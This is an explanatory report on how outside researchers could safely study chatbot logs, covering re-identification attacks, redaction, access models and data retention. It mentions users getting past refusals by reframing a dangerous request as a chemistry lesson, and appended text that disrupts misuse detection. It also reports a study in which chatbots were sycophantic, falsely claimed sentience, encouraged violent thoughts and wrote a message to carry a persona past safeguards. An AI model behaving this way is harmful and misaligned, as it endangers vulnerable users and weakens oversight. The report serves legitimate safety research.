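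One study tested an attack on WildChat and SWE-Chat, a collection of programmers' conversations with coding agents. The attacker knew who had written the older conversations and had to identify who wrote the most recent quarter. A Google model converted each conversation into a list of numbers, so that similar texts had similar numbers, and the attack assigned each new conversation to the author of the most similar older one. It linked at least one conversation to the correct author for 50 to 75% of the SWE-Chat users and up to about 10% of the WildChat users. At the same setting, it also wrongly matched 10% of the people who were not among the known authors.

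The SWE-Chat figure comes from only about 30 people. Programmers tend to come back to the same project, so the attack probably relied on subject matter at least as much as on style. This would also explain why rewriting the prompts in a uniform style made almost no difference.

An outside researcher would need a collection of the target's earlier chats to do this, and few people have one. The result matters more for separating sessions, because some of a user's conversations will still be recognisably by the same person even after a developer deletes the account numbers that connect them.

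### How automatic redaction works

Developers can't read millions of conversations to remove personal details, so they use software. Older tools such as Presidio combine fixed patterns, which work well for email addresses and card numbers, with a model that recognises names. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small language model that anyone can download and run on a laptop.

Privacy Filter reads the whole text once and estimates whether each token belongs to one of eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web links, private dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It also estimates whether the token begins, continues or ends an item. A second step chooses the most plausible sequence of labels, so that a street address is labeled as one item instead of several fragments. Other software then replaces each item with a placeholder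 such as [PRIVATE_PERSON].

The model card by OpenAI (2026) gives the filter's recall, meaning the share of personal details that it found, on several tests:

| Test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Artificial texts in six European languages | 98% |
| Passwords and keys in computer code | 96.5% |
| Artificial medical and legal questions | 79.5% |
| Short sentences with a clue before the detail, such as "my home landline number" | 86% |
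| Details with no clue | 58% |
| Addresses with no clue | 21% |

Small differences in recall matter a lot in a long conversation. If a filter finds each detail with a probability of 98% and a conversation contains ten, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. At 79.5% it is about 90%. (Real misses are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.)

Conversations also spread information over many turns. OpenAI tested a filter on texts in which a user says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number, then gives the number much later. The filter missed the number more often when it was further from that explanation.

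Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the filter on 32 datasets without adapting it to any of them. Recall was 70 to 85% on most collections of personal information but only 49% on English financial texts, where the filter caught formatted account numbers but missed details such as employers' names. It was much better at detecting email addresses and phone numbers than people's names and postal addresses, which vary more between cultures.

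Uppala also found that the filter failed almost completely on Ukrainian and Persian. But that test used names from news and encyclopaedia text, many of which belong to public figures whom the filter is supposed to leave alone, and the filter scored poorly on English too. In OpenAI's own tests on artificial personal details, recall was 89% for Russian and 86% for Arabic. The true figure for chats in these languages is probably between the two sets of results, and a developer would have to measure it on its own logs.

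OpenAI raised the filter's combined score for recall and precision on the medical and legal questions from 0.55 to 0.96 by training it on a tenth of the dataset's training examples. OpenAI uses an adapted version internally, so the figures for the public model may understate its own system's performance.

### What redaction leaves behind

A perfect filter would still leave most of the information that the web-search attacks used. For example, the message "I'm the only pharmacist on a children's cancer ward and I've just presented on dosing errors" contains no name, number or address. OpenAI says in its announcement that Privacy Filter "is not an anonymization tool".

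Wen and Li tested how much redaction helps by using Presidio to mask the named entities in 143 artificial interviews. Before masking, at least one of their 12 attack setups had identified the person in each interview. Masking reduced average accuracy only from 75% to 62%, and at least one setup still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. The useful clues were combinations of details, such as a job, a project and a period of time, expressed in ordinary words that a name detector is not designed to mask.

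A stronger method, replacing true details with plausible false ones, reduced the attacks' average accuracy to 34%. In 44 of the 143 interviews, no attack setup could then identify the person. Some models detected the contradictions but classified them as transcription errors. Another stronger method used a small model trained on records of earlier attacks to mask the information attackers had used, which reduced accuracy to 35%. No method stopped the attacks completely, and the better ones removed or falsified facts that a researcher might need.

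Privacy Filter is already used on real chats in Project Lily, where outside contractors read ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. Drawing on leaked documents, Cox (2026) reported in September in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that hundreds of contractors rated the chatbot's replies and sometimes saw whole conversations. They did not see usernames, and OpenAI said it tried to remove personal information first, but Cox saw real prompts that included sensitive personal details.

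Constantin (2026) adds in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI uses Privacy Filter for this step. Contractors could also see a summary above the prompt of what ChatGPT remembered about the user, which sometimes showed earlier uses and where the person might live. The summary partly undoes the removal of the username because it combines facts from several conversations. A developer preparing logs for outsiders could leave it out.

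Neither article reports that a contractor identified anyone. Project Lily weakens the argument against outside access that nobody should read users' chats, because people already read them for product development. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review. According to Constantin, it does so only for users who have switched the setting on, and it removes account identifiers first.

### A chat aggregate is an interpretation

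FlowKit's figure of 312 people moving from Harbour to Valley depends on how analysts define home, but once they agree on a definition, any computer will get the same answer from the same records. Counting "conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm" can't be done as mechanically, because a person or a model has to read each conversation and decide whether it qualifies.

Reasonable methods can give very different results. Yan and colleagues used two standard detectors to look for toxic language in their collection. One flagged 4.1% of users' messages and 1.6% of the chatbots' replies, while the other flagged 2.9% of users' messages and 3.2% of the replies. The results therefore conflict on whether users or chatbots were toxic more often.

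Yan and colleagues also had a model list each user's aims and judge whether the chatbot had met them. They checked 100 conversations by hand and found that the model had identified 85.1% of the aims correctly. For 92.5% of those, it had also judged correctly whether the chatbot met the aim, so both steps were right for about 79% of the aims.

An outsider who receives only the final percentage can't tell how much labeling error it contains. Checking requires comparing the labels with the conversations, which the outsider may not be allowed to see. Phone record analysis is much easier to check, because an analyst can test FlowKit's code on invented records and be fairly sure it will work on the real ones. Many chat results are also written descriptions, which can leak details in ways a table can't.

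### Rare events, exact words and bad faith

Safety evidence is often so rare that a threshold rule, which withholds results based on too few cases, would hide it. The evidence may also depend on exact wording. If a chatbot refuses a request for a dangerous recipe but answers when the user calls it a chemistry lesson, a summary such as "the user rephrased the request" leaves out how the user got past the refusal.

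Redaction can remove evidence that researchers need. In the example OpenAI published with Privacy Filter, the tool masks the sender's name, email address and phone number. It also masks a product's launch date, which identifies nobody. If it masked a polling date, an auditor could not tell whether the chatbot had given voters the wrong day.

Some chat users also try to mislead whoever is watching. They write half of their own records, whereas phone subscribers can only avoid being recorded by leaving their phones at home. Pham and colleagues tested a privacy defence that added text to the end of conversations to make a model place them under an unrelated topic. It did little to stop the attack from identifying authors, but it disrupted the grouping of conversations more than any other defence they tried. A scammer could try the same method against a system that groups conversations to find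 misuse.

Users who act in bad faith also make privacy harder to protect. Mireshghallah and colleagues found many users trying to get phone numbers or home addresses from the model. In a log of such attempts, the person who most needs protection may be the target, whose name appears in the middle of someone else's prompt.

Finally, an accurate description of how users got past a chatbot's safeguards, like a map of where a minority gathers, can be dangerous even if it identifies nobody. The description gives other people a method to copy. Output checkers for chat studies must therefore consider misuse as well as disclosure, and a statistician may not recognise a dangerous instruction. Researchers who study re-identification face the same problem. Li withheld the exact prompts, as did Lermen and colleagues. Wen and Li did not release their interviews or the identities behind them, but they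 plan to let others use the test through a hosted service with controlled access.

### What makes chat data easier to protect

A closed research environment protects against these attacks better than redaction does, because most of them depend on web search. Without search, three open-weight models in Wen and Li's tests could still name 15 to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training, compared with 47 to 48% for the best setups with search. All of those people had public profiles, so models should be able to name a much smaller share of ordinary users from memory.

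Many questions about chatbots also need only one conversation at a time. FlowKit needs weeks of records under the same pseudonym to work out where a subscriber lives, but a researcher can measure how often a chatbot gives a drug dose without a warning while treating every conversation as if it came from a different person. Someone who recognised the pharmacist in the conversation about her abstract would then have no direct way to find her conversation about IVF.

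Separating each user's conversations from one another gives imperfect protection, since Pham and colleagues could partly regroup conversations by author from the text alone. It also rules out some important studies. Without some link between conversations, a researcher can't find one group running a scam through two hundred accounts, or a user who becomes more dependent on a chatbot over several months.

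Developers can also draw a new random sample for each study. Suppose a developer stores a billion conversations a month and a study uses 100,000 of them. A user who had 100 conversations that month has about a 1% chance of appearing in the sample, so an attacker looking for a particular person will usually find nothing. Differencing also becomes harder, because two studies will have almost no conversations in common, so subtracting one result from the other won't isolate anyone. A ministry that needs to know how many people moved between two small districts can't sample location records this thinly, because the sample would include almost none of those people.

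If the harm an auditor is looking for appears in one conversation in a million, a random sample of 100,000 conversations will probably contain no examples, so the developer has to search the full log for them. The study may then include everyone who had such a conversation, and an attacker who knows about one of those conversations can expect to find it.

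## Choosing a form of access that fits the safety question

Depending on the form of access, an outside researcher may get anything from published percentages to full transcripts. The more revealing forms put users at greater risk, so it makes sense to keep them for questions that a less revealing form can't answer. A count is enough to find out how often a chatbot recommends a drug dose without a warning, but a researcher studying how a chatbot talked one patient out of seeing a doctor needs that conversation, and probably the patient's earlier ones too.

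### Published aggregates

The least revealing form of access is a set of figures that anyone can download. In February 2026 OpenAI launched OpenAI Signals, which it updates every quarter (OpenAI, 2026). Automated systems sort de-identified ChatGPT messages by topic, by whether they concern work, and by whether the user wants information, wants a task done or is just expressing something. OpenAI publishes each group's share of messages, along with figures on use by age and country. It withholds figures for small groups and adds differentially private noise to the rest.

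These figures are good for following broad trends. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) used the October release to report that practical advice had become the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, while coding help had fallen to 4.6%. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) noted that about a fifth of messages are now requests for information, but that the increase was smaller than in earlier data. The percentages alone don't show whether such a difference comes from the users, the sample or the way OpenAI labels messages.

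Researchers can't use Signals to answer most safety questions, because none of its topics covers a harm. OpenAI also excludes business accounts, users who say they are under 18, and anyone who has opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data. Someone studying how teenagers confide in ChatGPT would find almost no relevant data.

Comparing companies doesn't help much either. Google published its own figures in July, drawn from 15 million conversations in over 150 countries (Nordqvist, 2026, *What Google's new AI study tells us*), but each company sorts conversations differently. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) describes how three of them matched conversations to a US government list of work activities. Anthropic used Claude and reported results for specific tasks, Microsoft used GPT-4o and a broader set of activities, and OpenAI used GPT-5 mini and reported mainly at a still broader level.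 A gap between two companies' percentages may therefore come from their different categories.

### Questions the company runs for the researcher

A developer can also run an outside researcher's question on its logs and share the results. Anthropic Insights works this way, and Anthropic used it for three outside groups in its 2026 pilot. The researcher writes a question, called a facet, such as "Did the assistant give a drug dose without a warning?" A model answers it for every conversation in a sample. The system then groups conversations with similar answers into clusters, and the researcher receives a short description of each cluster and its size.

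For *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), academics working with Anthropic studied 249,834 randomly sampled Claude conversations in this way. They first tried some of their facets on 10,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection of chats, to see whether the answers varied enough to be useful. Anthropic then ran the analysis on the Claude conversations. The data also included each conversation's language, model version and number of turns, so the researchers could make comparisons such as between short and long conversations.

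Unlike published aggregates, this form of access lets outsiders choose what to count. They can estimate how common something is in a large random sample of real use without reading anyone's messages. But they can check the model's answers only on public chats, and its error rate may be different on Claude users' chats. They also have to trust the developer about what went into the sample. Before sharing the data for this study, Anthropic removed conversations that broke its usage policies, which made up less than 5% of the total, or up to about 13,000 conversations. Removing them makes little difference to a study of how people divide work with an AI system, but they may be the most important part of the log for a study of misuse.

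### Code sent to the data

The researcher can send a program instead of a question, as users of OpenSAFELY and OPAL do. OpenMined, a non-profit, builds open-source software for this. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two projects that used the software.

The first, in 2023, examined whether the recommendation algorithm of the French video platform Dailymotion promoted sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion put its records on a secure server, with each video's title, tags and a measure of how strongly the algorithm recommended it. The researchers wrote and tested their program using mock data from Dailymotion, then submitted it with their question and an explanation of what the program would do. Dailymotion reviewed all three and allowed the program to run on the real records. The researchers received the result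 without seeing those records, and found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Because Dailymotion did not hand over any of its data, neither side needed a long legal review.

The second project was a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body. It tested a model and used no logs, but it solved a problem that also arises in log research, where an auditor may want to keep her questions secret. The institute supplied biology questions and Anthropic supplied a model. Both went into a secure enclave, the kind of protected processor that Eurostat used in its prototype for phone records. Anthropic could read the code that fed the questions to the model, but it couldn't read the questions, and the institute couldn't copy the model. Each side had to approve the code before it ran. The enclave then issued certificates proving that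 it had run only the approved code. The run took less than two hours. Because this was a rehearsal, the model (GPT-2, from 2019) and the questions were already public.

Beers and Toner suggest that the simpler Dailymotion setup would also work for chatbot logs, for example to check whether a chatbot gives toxic replies. With the enclave, an auditor could probably also search the logs for phrases from a scam she is investigating, without telling the developer which phrases.

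The main advantage of sending a program, rather than a question for the company to run, is that the researcher knows exactly how the result was produced. If she needs a model to judge each conversation, she can send an open-weight model with fixed instructions, and anyone can later test the same model on public chats. However, mock data contain only what somebody thought to include. A program that works perfectly on them may miscount real conversations that mix two languages or include a pasted contract, and the researcher may never find out.

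A researcher who submits code also can't stop the developer from choosing which data it runs on. In OpenMined's projects so far, the company holding the data has had the right to refuse any question. The certificates cover the code but don't show whether the log is complete. Beers and Toner mention checks against companies deleting records before an audit, but only as a possible addition to future versions.

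### Hands-on analysis inside an enclave

Studies of Microsoft's Bing Copilot are the closest published examples, for chat logs, of the direct access that most trusted research environments allow. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) sampled up to 250 users per country over six months of 2024. The researchers set aside 1,346 conversations from 108 users to develop and validate a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories. Only these researchers had access to the data. They deleted the conversations after classification and based their analysis on the labels alone.

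A researcher with this kind of access can examine her classifier's errors, change the definition and count again. She can also follow one user across sessions if the records keep a stable pseudonym. Bing Copilot's records connect a user's sessions through account logins and cookies. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* repeated its analysis on WildChat using only hashed IP addresses, which it calls far less reliable. A family may share one address, and a phone may have several in a day. The paper also found many near-identical automated requests in the later part of WildChat and excluded everything from September 2024 onwards.

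Even with direct access, the researcher can't see what the developer removed before she arrived. Deleting the conversations afterwards protects the users, but it also prevents anyone else from checking the labels. An outside auditor would do better to have the data holder keep the sample inside the enclave for a fixed period, so a second team can repeat the work.

### Supervised reading of transcripts

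In some cases the researcher has to read the conversations, usually on the developer's premises and under conditions the developer sets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a recent example, METR's investigation at OpenAI's offices, in which three researchers spent six days on seven questions agreed in advance.

Reading conversations shows, word for word, what the user asked, how the system replied and what happened next. It is the best way to find out how someone got past a refusal. Its main limit is volume. If each reader gets through 200 short conversations a day, three people can read 3,600 in six days, which is a tiny part of any large developer's log, so someone has to choose which ones they read. If the developer chooses, the readers can describe the conversations they saw but can't say how typical they were. It is much better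 for the readers to write the search themselves and also get a random sample for comparison.

The researcher usually can't publish what she read, so her readers have to trust her description. The developer may also review the report before publication.

### Logs that users donate or share

Users can give researchers their own conversations without asking the developer. This gives outsiders the full text, and it is the only form of access that the developer doesn't control. Researchers have collected such logs in several ways:

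- In return for free access, WildChat's users clicked OK on a notice that included the words "I agree that my data may be published or shared", according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026).
- For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a company recruited and paid 2,626 people in the US for their ChatGPT and Gemini histories, which contained more than 1.1 million prompts. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on a much larger panel of 73,852 people who shared their ChatGPT conversations for a year, but publishes only totals.
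- Yan and colleagues used public share links. *sharetrawl*, a dataset that extends theirs, had 244,484 conversations from nine platforms by September 2026.

The last method raises a question about consent. The AI Incident Database (2025) records that search engines and archiving services had reportedly indexed over 100,000 shared chats, some containing passwords or business secrets. Many of those users probably meant to send a link to a friend and didn't know strangers could find it.

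With donated logs, the researcher can read everything and often follow one person for months. She can't tell how common anything is among all users, because people choose whether to donate and what to leave out. WildChat's users are anonymous, so nobody knows their ages or occupations, and heavy users seem to be overrepresented. The logs may also lack information that only the developer has. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated conversations with the companion chatbots Replika and Character.AI, of which 145 were suitable. Character.AI users create the characters that others talk to, and the transcripts didn't show how users had configured them. A researcher who finds a harmful reply in such a transcript can't tell whether it came from the company's model or from a character that a user had designed to be cruel.

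### The AI Observatory

In August 2026 researchers from Stanford, MIT and other institutions launched the AI Observatory, a public platform of donated logs, as an alternative to company reports. It is led by Shayne Longpre and Anka Reuel, who was also lead author of the list of open problems that recommended learning from OpenSAFELY. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* quotes Reuel on the companies' figures: "There is no independent source to corroborate it". The Observatory pools seven existing datasets that researchers collected with users' consent between 2023 and 2025. Together they contain 24,521 conversations between 5,000 users and 52 models, with 85,633 turns (a turn is a prompt and its reply).

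The researchers applied Anthropic's method of selecting conversations to their own collection and found that it would filter out 48% of the conversations. The filter suited Anthropic's question, because *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) was meant to measure which work tasks people use Claude for. Anthropic had also disclosed the filter. Deep Ganguli, who led the Anthropic team responsible, told Axios (*Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, 2025) that they had started with about a million conversations and kept only those about work.

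The results are misleading when people read them as figures for all use. In the same article, Axios wrote that 37.2% of queries sent to Claude were in the category most popular with programmers. If the filter had removed 48% of Claude's conversations, as it would in the Observatory's collection, the true share of all conversations would have been about 19% (37.2% of the remaining 52%). For safety research, the removed conversations may matter more than the ones Anthropic kept, because they probably include most conversations about health, loneliness and sex.

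*Bell Captains and Uber Drivers Already Know* (2026), a personal blog post about the Observatory's report, lists some large gaps of this kind. It reports that 16.7% of the Observatory's conversations contained sexual content, compared with 2.4% in Anthropic's figures.

Part of the gap may come from labelling, since one classifier could count a love scene for a novel as sexual content and another as fiction. The users probably differ too. The same post lists WildChat as one of the seven datasets, and some WildChat users probably had something to hide.

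The Observatory's sample has other limits. With 24,521 conversations, random error on the 48% figure is under one percentage point if each conversation counts as independent. How the conversations were collected matters far more. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) points out that datasets like these differ in how they recruited participants, what they offered them, which models they covered and when. Pooling seven such datasets doesn't produce a representative sample of users, because nobody knows how much weight to give each one. The sample averages only about 470 conversations per model, and the newest are from 2025, so it provides little evidence about current models. It would also contain only two or three examples of a harm that occurs in one conversation in 10,000.

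The Observatory is therefore better at showing what a company's figures leave out than at providing replacements for them.

### What full transcripts showed about delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) shows what researchers can learn from reading the chat histories of just 19 people, who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The histories contained 391,562 messages. Users or their relatives uploaded some of the logs through a survey. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, provided the others after removing identifiers.

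Five of the researchers read samples of every log then available and three logs in full. With a psychiatrist's guidance, they listed 53 types of recurring behaviour by the user or the chatbot, then reduced the list to 28. A model then read each message with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well the message fitted each type. For most types, a score of seven or more counted as a match. The researchers checked 560 messages by hand and found that the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another, although that agreement was only moderate.

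More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. These claims of sentience tended to appear near messages expressing romantic interest or friendship, and conversations went on much longer after those messages. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

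At a user's request, a chatbot wrote a ritual message meant to preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The user pasted the message into new conversations and kept refining it, and the chatbot claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior". A count of conversations about companionship would include each of these sessions without showing that the user was carrying the same persona from one to the next. Moore and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of Claude conversations are for emotional support, advice or companionship. That figure helps researchers judge how many people might be at risk, but they couldn't have discovered the pasted message from it.

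The study can't show how common such spirals are. The participants came forward because they had been harmed, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. There was no comparison group of ordinary users. The researchers also can't tell whether romantic messages make people talk for longer or people who talk for longer become romantic. But they did have evidence that a developer's log would lack, because journalists had investigated the real-life events behind some of the logs and their reporting supported what the users had written.

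### Matching the form to the question

| Safety question | Most suitable form | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How common is a known harm? | A company-run question or the researcher's code, on a large random sample | How many conversations the model mislabelled |
| What failures has nobody thought of? | Reading donated or supervised transcripts, then counting what turns up | Whether the readers saw the worst cases |
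| What happened in one incident? | Supervised reading of the full record, including tool calls and model versions | Whether the developer supplied every relevant record |
| Is someone misusing the system across many sessions? | Hands-on analysis in an enclave, with stable pseudonyms | Whether one person used several accounts |
| Is a company's published claim true? | The researcher's own code or hands-on analysis, on a sample she draws | Whether the log is complete |

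Many questions, such as how often a rare harm occurs, need two forms of access. Suppose a harm occurs in one conversation in 10,000, so a sample of 250,000 contains about 25 cases. If a model finds all 25 but also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, it will flag about 275 in total, which is 11 times too many. A researcher who receives only that total can't correct it. If she can also read a random 100 of the flagged conversations under supervision, she will find about nine real cases and can correct the estimate to roughly 25. She does this by reading 100 conversations rather than all 250,000.

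When the failures are unknown, people should read the logs first and count later, as Moore and colleagues did. Public logs are a reasonable place to start because researchers don't need permission to use them. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analysed 100,000 WildChat conversations but left out those tagged as adversarial or explicit. The conversations were also from 2023 and 2024, so the failures they contain may no longer occur, and they can't include newer ones.

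Studies of how one person's use changes over time need that person's sessions to be linked. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) compares population-level studies to satellite images of a continent, which show forests and cities but not life on the streets. Linking sessions increases the privacy risk, so a developer should do it only for studies that need it, and only inside the enclave.

More access doesn't always produce a better audit. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to audit a model, varying their access to its internal workings, the number of queries and the computing power. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access in measuring how differently the model treated two groups. But deeper access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real answer for its answer to a different input. They didn't test access to logs, but the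 same is probably true there: a researcher can estimate a rate from limited access if the developer is honest, but needs much more access to check whether the developer is honest.

A developer's published claim is the hardest thing to verify with donated logs. They can raise doubts about it, but the developer can always reply that the donors are unusual. A researcher could make better use of donors by asking permission to look up their conversations in the developer's log. She could then compare the developer's labels with the text of the conversations she finds. Any missing conversations that the donors hadn't deleted themselves would suggest that the log is incomplete. If the developer had removed 1% of conversations at random, checking 500 donated ones would have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of revealing at least one gap. The check would fail if the developer had removed only a rare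 kind of harmful conversation that doesn't appear in the donated logs.

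## Preparing the logs, the researchers and the workspace

Before outside researchers can run an analysis, the developer has to decide which conversations they may study, how long to keep those conversations, how to disguise users' identities, which researchers to admit and what to record about their work. Mistakes in choosing and keeping the conversations are the hardest to repair, because researchers can correct a bad query and run it again, but they can't study conversations that the developer has deleted or left out.

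### Which conversations the sample can include

The sampling frame is the set of conversations from which the developer draws a study's sample. For its 2026 pilot, Anthropic drew only on conversations from Free, Pro and Max accounts during a fixed period in April and May. It left out the Team and Enterprise plans, which it sells to organisations, and the API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. For Claude Code, its programming agent, it also left out anyone who had not agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

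Leaving out organisations helps to protect trade secrets, and Anthropic cites it as one reason why its published results are very unlikely to reveal a company's private software. But some serious misuse probably happens in the traffic that this frame excludes. Someone who wants ten thousand scam messages is likely to write a program that calls the API, because typing the requests into a chat window would take too long.

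| Left out of the sample | What a researcher could miss |
|---|---|
| API traffic | A program that mass-produces scam messages, or a companion app whose hidden instructions tell the model to make users feel guilty about leaving |
| Business plans | An employer that has a chatbot reject job applicants because of their age |
| Users who opted out | People who changed their settings because they expected someone to look |
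| Other months | A failure that began with a later model, or false voting information just before an election |

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), an announcement for API customers, lists several risks that may not be visible in a single request. Users may test the safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research, and an agent may continue after the user tells it to stop. A study of consumer chats can't measure how often any of this happens through the API.

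Opt-outs can distort a rate even when few people use them. Suppose 20% of conversations come from users who opted out, and misuse occurs in 5 of every 10,000 of those conversations and 1 of every 10,000 others. The true rate is 1.8 per 10,000 (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5), but a study that excludes the opted-out users will report 1 per 10,000. The developer can't fix this without overriding people's choices, but it can publish the share of all traffic that the sampling frame covers, so readers know how much is missing.

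The research question should determine which dates the logs cover. METR, one of the groups in Anthropic's pilot, wanted to compare how people used Claude Code before and after a new model came out, so Anthropic chose a period that included the release.

### How long the developer keeps the records

Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the developer discards each prompt and reply after processing the request. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite positions on whether to offer this with their most capable models.

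In June Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted the rule would be "unpopular with customers" but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

On 19 August OpenAI said it would continue to offer zero retention to eligible API customers, using a new system called Private Safety Processing. Prompts and replies stay on servers that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores them itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. In both versions, automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. An OpenAI manager gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and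 about remote access, or what security tools can detect, in another.

When the system finds a risk, OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of the alert. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to show OpenAI the text, for example to appeal. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report them.

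| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the text | Anthropic's staff, who leave a record each time | The customer |
| What the developer could show an auditor | Conversations from the past 30 days | Numbers of alerts, by category and severity |
| What the auditor could not check | Most of what happened earlier | Whether the alerts were right, and what the system missed |

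Thirty days is short for some investigations. If a gang builds up a scam over ten weeks, an auditor who starts on the last day will find less than half of it in the log. The developer could copy a sample into the research environment before deleting the rest, but then it would be keeping those conversations longer than it had promised. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, which helps researchers study misuse that its systems already recognise but not find misuse that those systems missed.

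Anthropic also promised not to use the retained data for "any non-safety-related purpose", according to its statement quoted in lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. This promise would probably allow a study of cyberattacks, but it would rule out a study of how lawyers use Claude.

OpenAI's design would leave an auditor with much less. She would need each customer's permission to read any of its text, and one of those customers may be the company she is investigating. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't explain how an automated system would detect coordination between two customers who store their records separately. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical details were not yet public, though OpenAI had promised a white paper for September.

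The two companies' positions have since moved closer together. On 2 September Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that Anthropic was retreating after complaints from businesses. Its new Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would eventually give them the privacy of zero retention. Records would still have to be kept for 30 days, but customers would store them on servers of their choice. The change is not complete, and customers still need ordinary 30-day retention to use models such as Claude Fable 5.1 unless Anthropic has expressly authorised an exception, according to its help page *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*.

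If both companies finish these systems, many business conversations will be stored on the customers' own servers, and no single research environment will contain them. Consumer chats will still be available, since OpenAI's zero retention does not apply to ordinary ChatGPT plans. Outside research will therefore probably focus on consumers even more than it does now, unless developers write research access into their business contracts.

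### Replacing account numbers with codes

Next, the developer removes direct identifiers. Even in tables, these can appear in unexpected places. One of the environments that Kavianpour and colleagues studied had to withdraw a dataset because a column meant for hospital names contained some private addresses. Any message in a chat log could contain identifiers, and automatic redaction will miss some.

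The account number needs different treatment, because researchers often need to know which conversations came from the same account. The developer can replace it with a code as follows:

1. It generates a long secret number for the study.
2. It combines each account number with the secret and runs them through a hash function, which produces a code that nobody can practically turn back into the original.
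3. It puts the code in the research copy and keeps the secret outside the research environment.

An account then has the same code throughout one study but a different code in the next. Without the secret, anyone with a list of account numbers could run them through the same function and look for matches. Kavianpour and colleagues found that health environments also generally use project-specific codes, which makes it impractical to combine data from two projects.

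Suppose a study without such a code finds 60 conversations in which a chatbot helped someone plan a fast lasting more than a week. They could have come from 60 people, which would mean the chatbot has a widespread problem, or all from one person, in which case the problem may be much rarer and a published description of the group would describe that person's illness. Neither the researcher nor an output checker who applies a minimum group size can tell which is true. Anthropic withholds any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, and it can count accounts only if it has kept some form of key.

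The code also lets the researcher report how many people a finding covers. Anthropic's study of Claude Code, for example, analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. Without a code for each user, it could have counted only sessions, and a few very heavy users could have dominated the results without anyone noticing. The developer also needs the code to find and remove a user's conversations if that user withdraws during a study.

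For many studies, the researcher doesn't need to see the codes, because the software can use them to count accounts and give her only the totals. She needs the codes only to follow behaviour across sessions, and even then a code doesn't always correspond to one person. Someone may have several accounts, and an API account may belong to a company whose app has 100,000 users.

### Approving projects and training people

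Health research environments approve the institution, the project and each researcher. UK Biobank requires an institution to have a record of legitimate health research and to sign a non-negotiable contract. Staff run background and sanctions checks on each applicant. Every year the institution must confirm that everyone with access is registered, and UK Biobank compares the resulting publications with the project it approved.

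An AI developer could copy most of this, but it would have to define the limits of each project more carefully, because researchers can use a language model to answer almost any question about a conversation. A researcher with permission to count missing dosage warnings could change one sentence of her instructions to the model and count users with HIV instead. Approval should therefore cover the exact questions, and she should need new approval before changing them.

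UK LLC, a research environment for data from long-running population studies, has a similar rule for AI models. Researchers must name the model in their application, explain how they will use it and request an amendment if it changes their research question. Staff regularly audit projects and outputs to check that researchers have kept to the approved scope. Researchers can bring a model in but can never take one out, because its weights (the numbers it learned in training) may contain participants' data. The ban on taking models out would be sensible for chat logs too. A researcher who trained a classifier on real conversations could publish its results and leave the classifier in the environment for the next team.

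Training should teach researchers who recognise someone in a chat to stop reading, tell the data holder and not search for more. Researchers will still make mistakes. Two of the 22 people Kavianpour and colleagues interviewed acknowledged that researchers sometimes ask to export data they aren't allowed to take out. These requests lead to a review, a formal warning and more training if necessary.

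Output checkers need their own training. The University of the West of England's *Output checking Introductory course* (2024) lasts about four hours and assumes that trainees already know the basics of disclosure control. Each trainee prepares two invented requests in advance, decides whether to approve them, reject them or ask for more information, and drafts feedback for the researcher. A course on chat logs could use invented cluster descriptions in the same way, such as one that identifies a small-town doctor without naming her and one that explains how to get past a safeguard.

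### Practice data

OpenSAFELY lets anyone write and test code on dummy data, even before applying for a project. A researcher uses its query language, ehrQL, to define a dataset, such as everyone over 60 who takes a certain drug. She then writes the statistical analysis in R, Python or Stata. The platform runs the code in order as separate steps, called actions. If she misspells a column name, the code fails on the dummy data, and she can fix it without anyone accessing a patient's record.

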